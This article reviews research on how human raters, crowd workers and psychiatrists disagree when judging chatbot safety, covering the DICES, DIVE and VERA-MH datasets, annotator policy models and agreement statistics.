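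Nine people are weak evidence for any claim about White men in general. Real differences may also have gone undetected because the groups were small. When Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same method to offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, with about 500 or more in each world region, many more results remained statistically significant. The index was 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa. Raters aged 18 to 30 also formed a distinct group, but only weakly (1.07).

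Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, used a Bayesian multilevel model instead. It gives every rater and every conversation its own baseline, so one severe rater or one shocking conversation is less likely to be mistaken for a group difference. They combined DICES-350 with 990 further conversations rated by people in the United States and India, for a total of 101,286 verdicts from 252 raters.

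Age had the clearest effect. Among White raters, the model's reference group, the estimates imply that if a typical Gen Z rater had a 30% chance of calling a conversation "unsafe", a rater in Gen X or older would have about a 13% chance. One sentence in the paper reverses the direction, but its table, chart and discussion all indicate that younger raters say "unsafe" more. Ethnicity and gender had no clear effects separately, but East Asian women were less likely to say "unsafe" than the two characteristics alone would predict. The difference was 0.78 on the model's underlying scale, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.46. If an East Asian man had a 30% chance of saying "unsafe", an East Asian woman would have about a 13% chance. South Asian women were more likely to say "unsafe" than the two characteristics alone would predict, by 0.50, but the interval for that estimate narrowly includes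 zero.

Homan and colleagues did not correct these intervals for the number of estimates in the model, which was more than sixty. The age effect would remain after almost any correction, but the result for East Asian women might not. Adding combinations of characteristics did little to improve prediction, since the models with and without them both accounted for about 60% of the variation. Most of that came from the separate baselines for raters and conversations.

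GRASP found nothing for age because it measures whether members of a group agree about the same conversations, while the multilevel model estimates whether a group says "unsafe" more often on average. Young raters can be stricter overall and still disagree with one another about which replies are unsafe. The larger dataset may also have helped reveal an age effect.

Some of the most striking findings are based on very few raters. Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and the study had only ten Indigenous raters across all education levels. Nearly everyone in their "South Asian" category lived in India, so the category mixes ethnicity with nationality. The conversations on which South Asian women differed most from other raters included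 some for which the women may have lacked cultural context. In those cases, the disagreement could come from a lack of information about American life, and a short explanation might remove it.

### What dense ratings allow

The first benefit of a hundred raters is a usable soft label, the share of raters who call a reply unsafe. If half the population would call a reply unsafe, the share in a random sample of 104 has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With five raters, the margin is about 44 points, and the share can take only six values. A developer checking whether a filter is calibrated to raters can therefore learn something from each DICES conversation, whereas with sparse ratings they can measure calibration only as an average over many items.

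With so many ratings per conversation, a researcher can also simulate the usual labeling process by repeatedly drawing three or five of the 104 raters, taking the majority label each time, and counting how often it changes. Aroyo and colleagues recommend the dataset for this purpose but do not report how often the label changes. The expected rate can be calculated from probability if raters choose between only two answers and each panel is drawn at random from a large pool.

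| Share of the pool behind its majority verdict | Three-person panel reverses it | Five-person panel reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 32% |
| 70% | 22% | 16% |
| 80% | 10% | 6% |
| 90% | 3% | 1% |

The 70% row is probably closest to a typical DICES conversation. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that, on average, 69% of the women and 71% of the men gave the most popular answer within their gender. Paying for five raters instead of three would help only modestly at that level of agreement. The large number of votes also helps explain why the Dawid-Skene method labeled these conversations with such high confidence in Kohli's test.

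Drawing panels from one group at a time shows how much recruitment can matter. For the lynching-tree conversation, a panel of five Black raters would say "unsafe" about 84% of the time, and a panel of five White raters about 25% of the time. A panel of five from the whole pool would contain about one person from each group, too few to reveal the split. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant likewise found in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* that existing aggregation methods erase differences between intersecting groups in safety data.

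Collecting so many ratings per conversation limits how many conversations a dataset can cover. The 123 raters produced 43,050 conversation ratings, enough to give 14,350 conversations three ratings each. A guard model needs many varied examples, so few developers would collect ratings this densely for their entire training set. Dense ratings seem more practical for a test set, or for an early sample that shows which kinds of raters a larger project should recruit. Homan and colleagues go further and recommend using more raters per item when money is short, even if that means rating fewer items. However, dense ratings do not correct for a badly chosen pool of raters. The same 104 people judged every conversation in DICES-350, so any peculiarities in their judgment affect the whole dataset.

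### Limits of the DICES results

The conversations came from deliberate attempts to provoke an early chatbot, so they probably contain more borderline and offensive material than ordinary traffic. Disagreement rates in DICES are therefore not reliable estimates of the rates in everyday use. Current models also fail differently, and five turns of chat cannot represent a long conversation or an agent's actions.

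The demographic categories are broad and American. "Asian" covers people with origins in very different countries, and the design leaves out religion, politics and disability. Aroyo and colleagues describe demographics as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. A group average can therefore support a decision about which raters to recruit, but it explains little about why any member voted as they did. The PluriHarms study tests the separate question of how well group membership predicts an individual's vote.

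Aroyo and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere differences in belief from rater error or poor task design. Later researchers have reanalyzed the ratings to infer the policy each rater seems to apply.

### Images, comments and severity scales

Group differences also appear when people judge images. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset built from 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. The 637 raters who remained after quality checks fell into 30 groups, defined by two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. Each pair received about 32 ratings, roughly one from each group. Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

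The average differences between groups were small. A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 probability of giving a higher score for harm to herself than a randomly chosen man gave for harm to himself, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for Gen Z compared with Gen X, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter. When raters estimated harm to others, the gender and ethnic figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53, so people seem to differ less about what might offend someone else than about what offends them.

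Rastogi and colleagues also calculated GRASP's association index, and three results remained significant after correction: 1.12 for Black raters overall, 1.30 for Black millennials and 1.39 for Black members of Gen Z. In DICES, the index for Black raters was only 1.06 and not significant. Ethnicity mattered in both datasets, and more so in combination with another characteristic, but different groups stood out, so a developer could not safely use results on one kind of content to choose a rater pool for another.

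DIVE used the kind of resampling that DICES makes possible. For each image, it drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, compared the verdicts, and repeated this 100 times. Of the 450 bias-related pairs, South Asian, Latine and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 (about 5% to 6%) that other raters usually passed. These counts are less reliable than the 100 repetitions suggest, because each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image. The draws kept reusing the same few people, and six others from that group might have voted differently.

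DICES's experts were stricter than its crowd, but the reverse seems true in DIVE, where raters trained in safety policy missed many of the bias-related images that diverse raters considered harmful. Part of this reversal comes from DIVE's design. Its team favored images on which opinions were split, put images that most policy raters had passed at the front of the selection order, and counted the higher of each diverse rater's two harm scores. The comparison shows that the policy raters were weaker on bias than on explicit or violent imagery, but it cannot establish how often they miss harm in general.

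Raters left 5,372 written comments, which help to explain the scores. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that they often used moral and emotional reasoning that did not fit the developer's categories, and worried more about harm to other people than to themselves. Some commented on distorted or poor-quality images. Raters can therefore object to both a low-quality image and a hateful one, and a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" does not show which problem they saw. The instructions also influenced which images raters flagged and how they justified it, so some apparent differences in values may depend on how the developer worded the task.

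A five-point scale records more than a yes-or-no label, but groups may use its points differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the DIVE ratings. It measured whether images were more likely to be unsafe by a reference standard at each higher point on the scale, and whether a group's scores separated unsafe images from safe ones.

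The groups' results depended on whose judgments they were compared with. Latine and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure when compared with trained raters who followed written guidelines, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. Black groups did worst on both measures when compared with all the other crowd raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalized groups better than the crowd's collective judgment does.

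Developers often screen raters for quality by comparing their answers with a reference. Depending on the reference they choose, this screening could make either Latine and East Asian raters or Black raters look unreliable. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups, and propose selecting the most responsive raters within each group instead. That would keep every group in the pool but still favor the members who agree most with the developer's chosen reference.

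## Annotator Policy Models: separating mistakes, unclear rules and differences in values

When a rater's labels differ from the experts', the right response depends on why. The developer could ask raters to explain each label, but this is expensive, and psychologists have found since the 1970s that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. Explanations from language models are also unreliable. Oesterling and colleagues at Apple instead try to infer each rater's standard from the labels alone, and call the result an Annotator Policy Model.

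### From labels to rules

The method starts with a list of 483 concepts that might matter for safety. To build it, the team had GPT-4o pick out relevant words and phrases from BeaverTails, a public collection of chatbot answers with safety labels. They then removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group, so "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition".

Next, software measured how close each text was in meaning to each concept, and the team marked the closest concepts, about ten per text, as present. These marks are meant to record facts that don't depend on a rater's opinion, such as whether a text mentions a weapon. Every rater's model uses the same marks, so differences between the models should come from how the raters weigh the concepts.

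The team then fitted a simple model to each rater's labels, in one of two forms. The weighted form adds up a score:

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃

Each c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. No weight w may be negative, and a higher score means a higher probability of "unsafe". The starting value b comes out negative, so a text with no relevant concepts counts as safe. In the model of GPT-4o's labels for answers about drugs and weapons, "weaponry" has a weight of 1.33 and "danger" only 0.08.

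The rule is a list of conditions, and a text counts as unsafe if it meets any one of them. GPT-4o's list includes "weaponry", "evasion techniques", and "substances" together with "drug consumption methods".

Both forms can only add evidence of harm. Oesterling and colleagues reason that people call a text unsafe because of something in it, but don't call a text safe because it discusses a harmless topic such as food. To compare two raters, they list the rules that appear in only one rater's model.

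### Tests on language models

The team first tested the method on labels from five language models. The table shows the rule form's results on WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, and on BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons.

| Language model acting as rater | BeaverTails: all verdicts matched | BeaverTails: "unsafe" verdicts matched | WildGuardMix: all verdicts matched | WildGuardMix: "unsafe" verdicts matched |
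|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 78% | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 75% | 77% | 62% |
| Qwen2-7B | 71% | 53% | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 72% | 77% | 55% |

Oesterling and colleagues summarize the accuracy as above 80%. Even in the weighted form, that holds for only three of the five language models, and only on BeaverTails. The rules are meant to explain the "unsafe" verdicts, so those matter more, but on WildGuardMix the rules reproduced only slightly more than half of them.

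Some of the rules also look like coincidences. On WildGuardMix, the models of both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B treat any mention of vaccination as unsafe. GPT-4o probably doesn't label texts unsafe just because they mention vaccination. The rule applied to only 0.5% of the texts, and most of those were probably unsafe for some other reason.

In a second test, the team created a known difference by having GPT-4o label the texts twice, once with an instruction to treat weapons as safe and once with an instruction to treat drugs as safe. Of the two resulting models, the concepts unique to the first all concerned drugs, and those unique to the second all concerned weapons. The method can evidently find a large difference that its concept list covers, but differences between human raters are likely to be subtler.

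In the third test, GPT-4o rewrote texts that a rater had called unsafe, removing the concepts the rater's model relied on, and the rater judged them again. Many verdicts changed to "safe", and the models correctly predicted most of the new verdicts. But one edit turned instructions for shipping a bomb into instructions for shipping a gift, which almost any rater would accept. A more demanding test would change only a feature that matters in one rater's model and not in another's, then check whether only the first rater's verdict changed.

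Another edit added a note calling a Molotov cocktail recipe fictional but left the recipe intact. GPT-4o, acting as the rater, then labeled the text safe. A model that can only add evidence of harm cannot represent a disclaimer that moves the rater's label toward safe.

### Human raters in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES-350, in which the same large group of people rated all 350 chatbot conversations. They wrote a new list of 54 concepts, including behaviors such as "model: changing the subject", and had a small language model mark where each occurred. They fitted one rule model to each rater's overall verdicts and another to the experts' gold labels, then looked for rules that appeared in a rater's model but not in the experts' model.

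Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot's reply was safe. The task was to judge the reply, so Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a mistake that calls for clearer instructions and better quality control.

Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled the example replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues think the objection is reasonable, since a chatbot that lets a harmful remark pass may seem to accept it. They attribute the disagreement to policy ambiguity because the rule does not specify whether deflection is enough, and they think the developer should decide and write the answer down. The experts may not have had a settled answer either, since they chose "unsafe" for the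 "so scrawny" conversation, in which the chatbot also deflected with a question.

The team looked for value pluralism by fitting models to the majority verdict within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later praised the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, college-educated raters, unlike those with no education beyond high school, objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough.

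Most groups' models also had rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. A filter trained on majority labels would not learn to block those replies. Oesterling and colleagues say such differences call for deliberation about how to accommodate the groups.

### The removed raters

Oesterling and colleagues report using 123 raters and 43,050 labels. These totals include the 19 people Aroyo and colleagues had removed, some for giving every conversation the same label. These raters would be easy to include by accident, because the version of DICES-350 in the catalog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning toolkit, has the same 123 raters and no field marking the 19.

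This could affect the finding about mistakes. In DICES, the users were trying to provoke the chatbot, so a rule such as "the user discusses something harmful" would fit many verdicts from a rater who called everything unsafe. Careless clicking would then look like a misreading of the task. A rater who called everything safe would produce no rules. Oesterling and colleagues do not report how many raters judged the user's message, so the 19 could account for much of this pattern or almost none of it. Repeating the analysis on the remaining 104 would show how much.

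The removed raters were also unevenly spread across the groups. They included 8 of the 36 Millennials but 4 of the 31 older raters, and 14 of the 61 men but 5 of the 62 women. In the worst case, if those eight Millennials always said "unsafe", only 11 of the other 28 would have to agree to make it the group's majority verdict. Some apparent differences between age groups or between men and women may therefore come from poor-quality ratings.

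The group sizes also weaken one of the team's explanations. The distinctive rules explained fewer of the disagreements with the majority for Gen Z, college-educated, female and White raters. Oesterling and colleagues say this is because these are the largest groups in their categories, so the majority's rules already resemble theirs. That is plausible for Gen Z, who made up 56 of the 123 raters, but women outnumbered men by only one, as did White raters Black raters (30 to 29).

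### Other explanations for the same labels

Some of the raters who seemed to misread the task may have read it correctly. Aroyo and colleagues report that the safety questions asked whether the *conversation* contained harmful content, bias and so on, while the screen highlighted the chatbot's last reply. A rater who took the questions literally would judge the whole conversation. The instructions would then be at fault, and quality control that removed these raters would exclude people who had followed them.

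The group rules have a different weakness, which is that they can fit a conversation by chance. There are 316,251 ways to choose four concepts from a list of 54, and only 350 conversations to explain, so a search can easily find a combination that singles out one conversation. This may have happened with the tea example. Its rule requires false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user who is discussing a possible action, and a chatbot that refuses to answer, which poorly describes a chatbot suggesting tea for a cough.

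Oesterling and colleagues checked the weighted models by refitting them 1,000 times on samples of the data. Most weights were stable, with some exceptions in the models for racial groups. However, the examples of group differences come from the rule form. The team did not test these examples by randomly reassigning raters to groups, a test Prabhakaran and colleagues used for their association index.

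DICES contains better evidence on some of these issues. One of its 16 safety questions covers medical, legal, financial or relationship advice. If the college-educated raters answered "yes" to that question for the tea conversation, their objection is clear without a model.

Even with reliable rules, it would be hard to separate ambiguity from pluralism. Oesterling and colleagues attribute disagreement over changing the subject to ambiguity when individual raters differ from the experts, and to pluralism when Millennials differ from older raters, though the objection is much the same in both cases. Settling the ambiguity would also mean deciding whether politeness toward a false belief is harmful, which is a question of values. The team acknowledges that its models show who disagrees about what, "but not why".

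### Only ever stricter

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, so that the combined model flags anything any of these groups considers harmful. They present this as a more inclusive way to model raters, not as a new method of aggregation. In a filter, though, it would let any included group block a chatbot's reply, and each added rule could only increase the number of blocked replies.

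The combined model therefore cannot represent people who think the filter blocks too much. In DICES, white men stood out for calling more replies safe, and adding rules could not make the filter reflect that view. The crowd was also more lenient than the experts in most of their disagreements, yet in all three of the team's examples of individual disagreement, the rater said "unsafe" and the experts said "safe".

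Researchers can also run the comparison in the other direction, to find rules that the experts' model has and a rater's model lacks. This would show what the rater tolerates, but it could not express an exception, such as allowing a slur when a teacher quotes it to explain it. To capture that exception, someone would have to define the harmful use as a separate concept, such as "slur used as an insult". Whoever writes the list of concepts therefore decides which exceptions a rater's model can contain.

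### Recording beliefs or enforcing a rule

Changing the rules is a more direct way to test whether unclear rules cause disagreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20. All the raters judged the same 200 Twitter posts, but each group had different instructions.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
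|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement. The short definition made no useful difference, and the raters who used it tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues infer that people rely on their own views when a rule leaves room for interpretation.

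The raters who followed the guidelines may have disagreed about hate just as much as the others did, since their instructions told them to set their own views aside. Their high agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently, which they can do even when they think the rule is wrong. It doesn't show that three-quarters of the disagreement came from ambiguity.

Röttger and colleagues use the experiment to argue that a dataset should have one of two purposes. In a *prescriptive* dataset, raters must follow one written standard, which suits a company that needs a filter to apply its content policy. If raters disagree, either they misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. Writing the standard down also lets people criticize it, but somebody still has to choose it, and they may ignore people who were not consulted.

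A *descriptive* dataset records what different people believe. It needs a defined population and many raters per item, and disagreement may be what the researcher wants to measure. The drawback is that errors can't be identified, because there is no correct answer to compare labels with. Röttger and colleagues warn that most datasets aren't clearly intended either to enforce a standard or to measure opinion, so they do neither well.

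DICES has elements of both a survey of beliefs and an exercise in enforcing rules. Its designers recruited a varied pool to record different views of safety, but some of the questions concern company policy, and the experts' labels serve as a reference answer. This complicates Oesterling and colleagues' diagnosis, because a rater's view that changing the subject is inadequate reveals a gap in the rule only if raters were supposed to enforce one. If DICES is a survey of beliefs, that view is simply an answer to the question.

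For datasets that enforce a rule, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they based each label on, which most projects don't keep track of. If two raters cited the same guideline but chose opposite labels, the developer would know which guideline to examine. Citing a guideline is less work for raters than writing a full explanation, although they might still choose the guideline after deciding on the label.

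### Asking about features or about violations

The wording of the question can also change the labels, even when the rule stays the same. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) with four invented policies: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features. The comment guidelines, for example, banned obscene language, threats, and negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion.

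One group of participants said whether each feature was present in an item, without seeing the policy. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a participant said "yes" to any of the three features. A separate group read the policy and said directly whether the item violated it. Each policy had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people judged each item under each condition.

The feature questions produced more violations under all four policies, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. People who judged violations also reported fewer of the individual features, for 11 of the 12 features tested. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise merely because any single "yes" counted as a violation, which gave participants three chances to object.

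Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Telling participants the purpose of the feature questions did not remove the difference. Asking whether an item complied with the policy, instead of whether it violated it, had no significant effect, and neither did the order of the questions. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" amounts to an accusation, but did not test this directly.

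The evidence is weakest for comments, the case closest to a safety filter. Only 3.5% of individual comments received significantly different labels under the two conditions, no more than chance could produce at the 5% significance level. The figure rose to about 10% when participants answering the feature questions knew the purpose was to check whether comments were respectful. All participants were crowd workers in the United States or Canada. The researchers had selected items in which a prohibited feature was arguably present, so ordinary content would probably show smaller gaps.

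Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers on feature labels and on direct judgments of violations, then tested both against people's direct judgments. The classifiers trained on feature labels wrongly reported violations more often under all four policies. Their average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. For comments, replacing feature labels with direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model. These results depend on treating the direct judgments as correct, so a developer who thought that people were too forgiving might prefer the classifiers trained on feature labels.

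Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger's approaches as asking raters factual questions, because even the raters with detailed guidelines judged whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, not whether it broke a platform's rules. The distinction is narrow, since applying a long list of criteria is close to judging a violation. Still, a developer has to decide both whose standard the raters should apply and whether to ask them about features or violations. Neither experiment varied both choices, so they do not show whether detailed guidelines would close the gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found.

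The overall verdicts in DICES resemble Balagopalan and colleagues' feature labels, since a "yes" to any of the 16 questions counted as "unsafe". If a rater had an independent 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, 28% of harmless replies would receive an "unsafe" verdict. The raters might well have called fewer replies unsafe if asked directly whether each one broke Google's rules. That would have further widened the gap between them and the stricter experts.

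## Psychiatrists who disagree about safe replies to people in distress

When ordinary raters disagree about what is unsafe, a developer can let experts decide, as Google did for the gold labels in DICES. The case for this looks strongest in fields such as mental health, where mistakes are dangerous and a profession has long experience of them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether psychiatrists agree about how a chatbot should answer people in distress.

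### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders. Four language models answered each one, producing 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply without knowing which model had written it.

They rated each reply on five-point scales for eight factors: the severity of potential harm, its likelihood, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical usefulness, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply conveyed an AI's limits and the need for professional help. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together and discussing practice replies they had scored differently.

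Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies:

intraclass correlation = variation between replies / (variation between replies + variation between raters + remaining variation)

Variation between raters means that some are stricter than others overall. The remaining variation includes disagreements about particular replies and inconsistency. If all three psychiatrists always gave the same score, the result would be 1.

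The results ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. The figure for all factors pooled was 0.27, so only about a quarter of the variation came from differences between the replies. A common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

Krippendorff's alpha, a second measure of agreement, was −0.203 for boundaries, so the psychiatrists disagreed more than if all their scores had been shuffled at random. Alpha was also negative for three other factors, but too close to zero to distinguish from it.

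The psychiatrists differed mainly in how strictly they scored. Rater C gave 92% of the replies a 2 for boundaries, while Rater A's scores were spread across 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 replies that Rater A scored 4, Rater C scored 163 as 2. The intraclass correlation for the same scores was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists agreed a little about which replies were better. Jafari and colleagues are therefore not quite right to take the negative figure to mean that when one rater scored a reply high, the others scored it low.

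According to the paper's abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In the detailed results, they disagreed marginally more about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Scores differed from the panel's mean by an average of about 0.60 points for both hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest. These differences between topics are small on a five-point scale, although the one between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

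### Three clinical outlooks

In interviews after the scoring, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally accepted replies that avoided harm even if they offered little help. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and so counted a safe reply as a failure if it was cold enough to make someone close the chat. Rater C emphasized culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot cannot determine how isolated its user is or whom they could turn to, Rater C gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply included an explicit statement that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied on boundaries if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

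If Rater A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it 2, their average is 3. In the scoring guide, a 3 means that the reply has a partial disclaimer but is still a little too directive, and neither rater judged it that way. Adding psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it might still reflect a standard that no psychiatrist holds. By the standard formula, it would take nine raters to raise the pooled reliability to 0.75, which counts as excellent under the same guideline, and 32 to do so for boundaries.

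Like many committee decisions, a compromise can be reasonable even if it is nobody's first choice. Jafari and colleagues' better objection is that nobody chose this compromise. It resulted from the decision to average the scores of whichever psychiatrists happened to be on the panel.

They also argue that further discussion could not settle the dispute, because one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy. The scoring guide gives some reason to doubt this. It defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role with a recommendation of professional care where needed. A reply that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from ambiguity in the guide, and a clearer guide could make the scores agree. Whoever writes it would still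 have to choose between Rater A's standard and Rater C's.

### How much the low agreement proves

The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and each outlook was represented by one person. It therefore cannot separate the influence of a school of thought from that of an individual's temperament or habits with a rating scale. The psychiatrists were interviewed after they had done the scoring, so some of their explanations may be rationalizations.

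The raters judged each reply as an isolated text, without much of the information a clinician would normally use. Rater B pointed out that the same reply could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that two raters might imagine different patients. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information. But more information does not guarantee consensus. Jafari and colleagues note that in field trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, chance-corrected agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across diagnoses.

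The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the replies differ in quality. Suppose the variance from raters and other sources totals 0.6. If the variance between replies is 0.2, the correlation is 0.25. If the variance between replies were 1.0, the same raters would reach 0.63. Four capable chatbots answering the same messages may have produced fairly similar replies, which would make even careful raters look unreliable.

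The harm scores suggest that this happened. The psychiatrists' average scores for severity and likelihood of harm all lay between 3.9 and 4.8. On the printed scales a 5 means no foreseeable harm, but Jafari and colleagues discuss high scores as signs of greater harm and conclude that Rater C saw the most danger. The printed scales are more plausible, because the reverse would mean that all three psychiatrists considered the typical reply seriously dangerous. If the printed scales are right, Rater C considered the replies the least harmful of the three and still found them poor on boundaries and empathy. Much of the disagreement would then be about how good a reply was, and there might have been fewer disputes over a filter that blocked only dangerous replies.

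### Reading OpenAI's agreement figures

OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists the simpler question of whether a reply was desirable. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as "fair inter-rater reliability".

These figures look far better than Jafari and colleagues' results, but they are raw agreement, which depends heavily on how often the clinicians reject replies. Suppose two clinicians agree on 75% of replies and each rejects half. Guessing at those rates would give agreement of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so Cohen's kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. If they still agree on 75% but each rejects only a fifth, guessing would give 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22.

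| Share of replies each clinician rejects | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 75% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 35% | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

OpenAI published neither a chance-corrected figure nor the share of replies its clinicians rejected, so its results could fall anywhere in this table. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of the problem. Its coders judged whether chatbot answers to mental health questions recommended consulting a professional. They agreed 77% of the time, but they said "yes" to 74% of the answers, and chance-corrected agreement was only 0.39.

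Disagreement of this size matters less for comparing models, which was OpenAI's main use of the ratings. Its clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. A strict clinician and a lenient one can agree that one model is better while disagreeing about many individual replies. The disagreement matters more for a filter, which has to classify each reply.

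### Higher agreement on VERA-MH

Clinicians have agreed much more closely on VERA-MH, a benchmark developed by the mental health care company Spring Health to test how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. But *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an early trial, two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. It attributes the disagreement to limited training and unclear rating options.

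The company then revised the scoring guide and tried again. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. The clinicians graded five aspects of the chatbot's behavior on a scale from "best practice", through flawed but probably harmless, to "high potential for harm". They could also mark an aspect as irrelevant if the user had shown no sign of risk. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, compared with −0.20 to 0.21 for the eight factors in Jafari and colleagues' study.

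Bentley and colleagues say that clinicians still disagreed 25% of the time, counting every case in which the three were not unanimous. The early trial counted disagreement between pairs of clinicians, and by that count disagreement fell from 57% to 17%.

Several changes could explain the improvement. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. They also saw whole conversations that varied widely in quality, which makes agreement by chance less likely. The new guide also settles the question that divided Raters A and C by classifying failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm".

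As with Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines, the higher agreement does not show that the clinicians would have written the same rule. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have inflated the clinicians' agreement. The researchers were also employees and held equity in the company.

The disagreements that remained were often extreme. The most common was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 63 of the 229 mismatched pairs. The scoring method helps explain this, because the most serious fault determines the rating. Two clinicians who disagree only about whether a chatbot needed to provide a crisis line can give the same reply ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

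A more varied group of clinicians agreed less. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians applied detailed criteria to 30 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.55 across two rounds of rating and calibration. They disagreed, for example, about how actively a chatbot should look for signs of risk when its questions might introduce new worries. Mock and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in values, priorities and assumptions. Some of it may have a simpler cause, since the clinicians struggled to tell "partly met" from the other options, and many of their ratings concerned only whether a criterion applied.

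### What expertise can settle

The best argument for using expert raters is that they know about consequences lay raters may overlook. In the VERA-MH study, 53% of the clinicians' ratings of how the chatbot confirmed risk were "high potential for harm" because it had failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. A lay rater could easily approve a warm, sensible reply without noticing that the chatbot hadn't asked about this. None of these studies had lay raters judge the same replies, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

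Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. Clinicians may therefore be better at judging whether a reply follows good practice than at predicting how it will affect a particular user.
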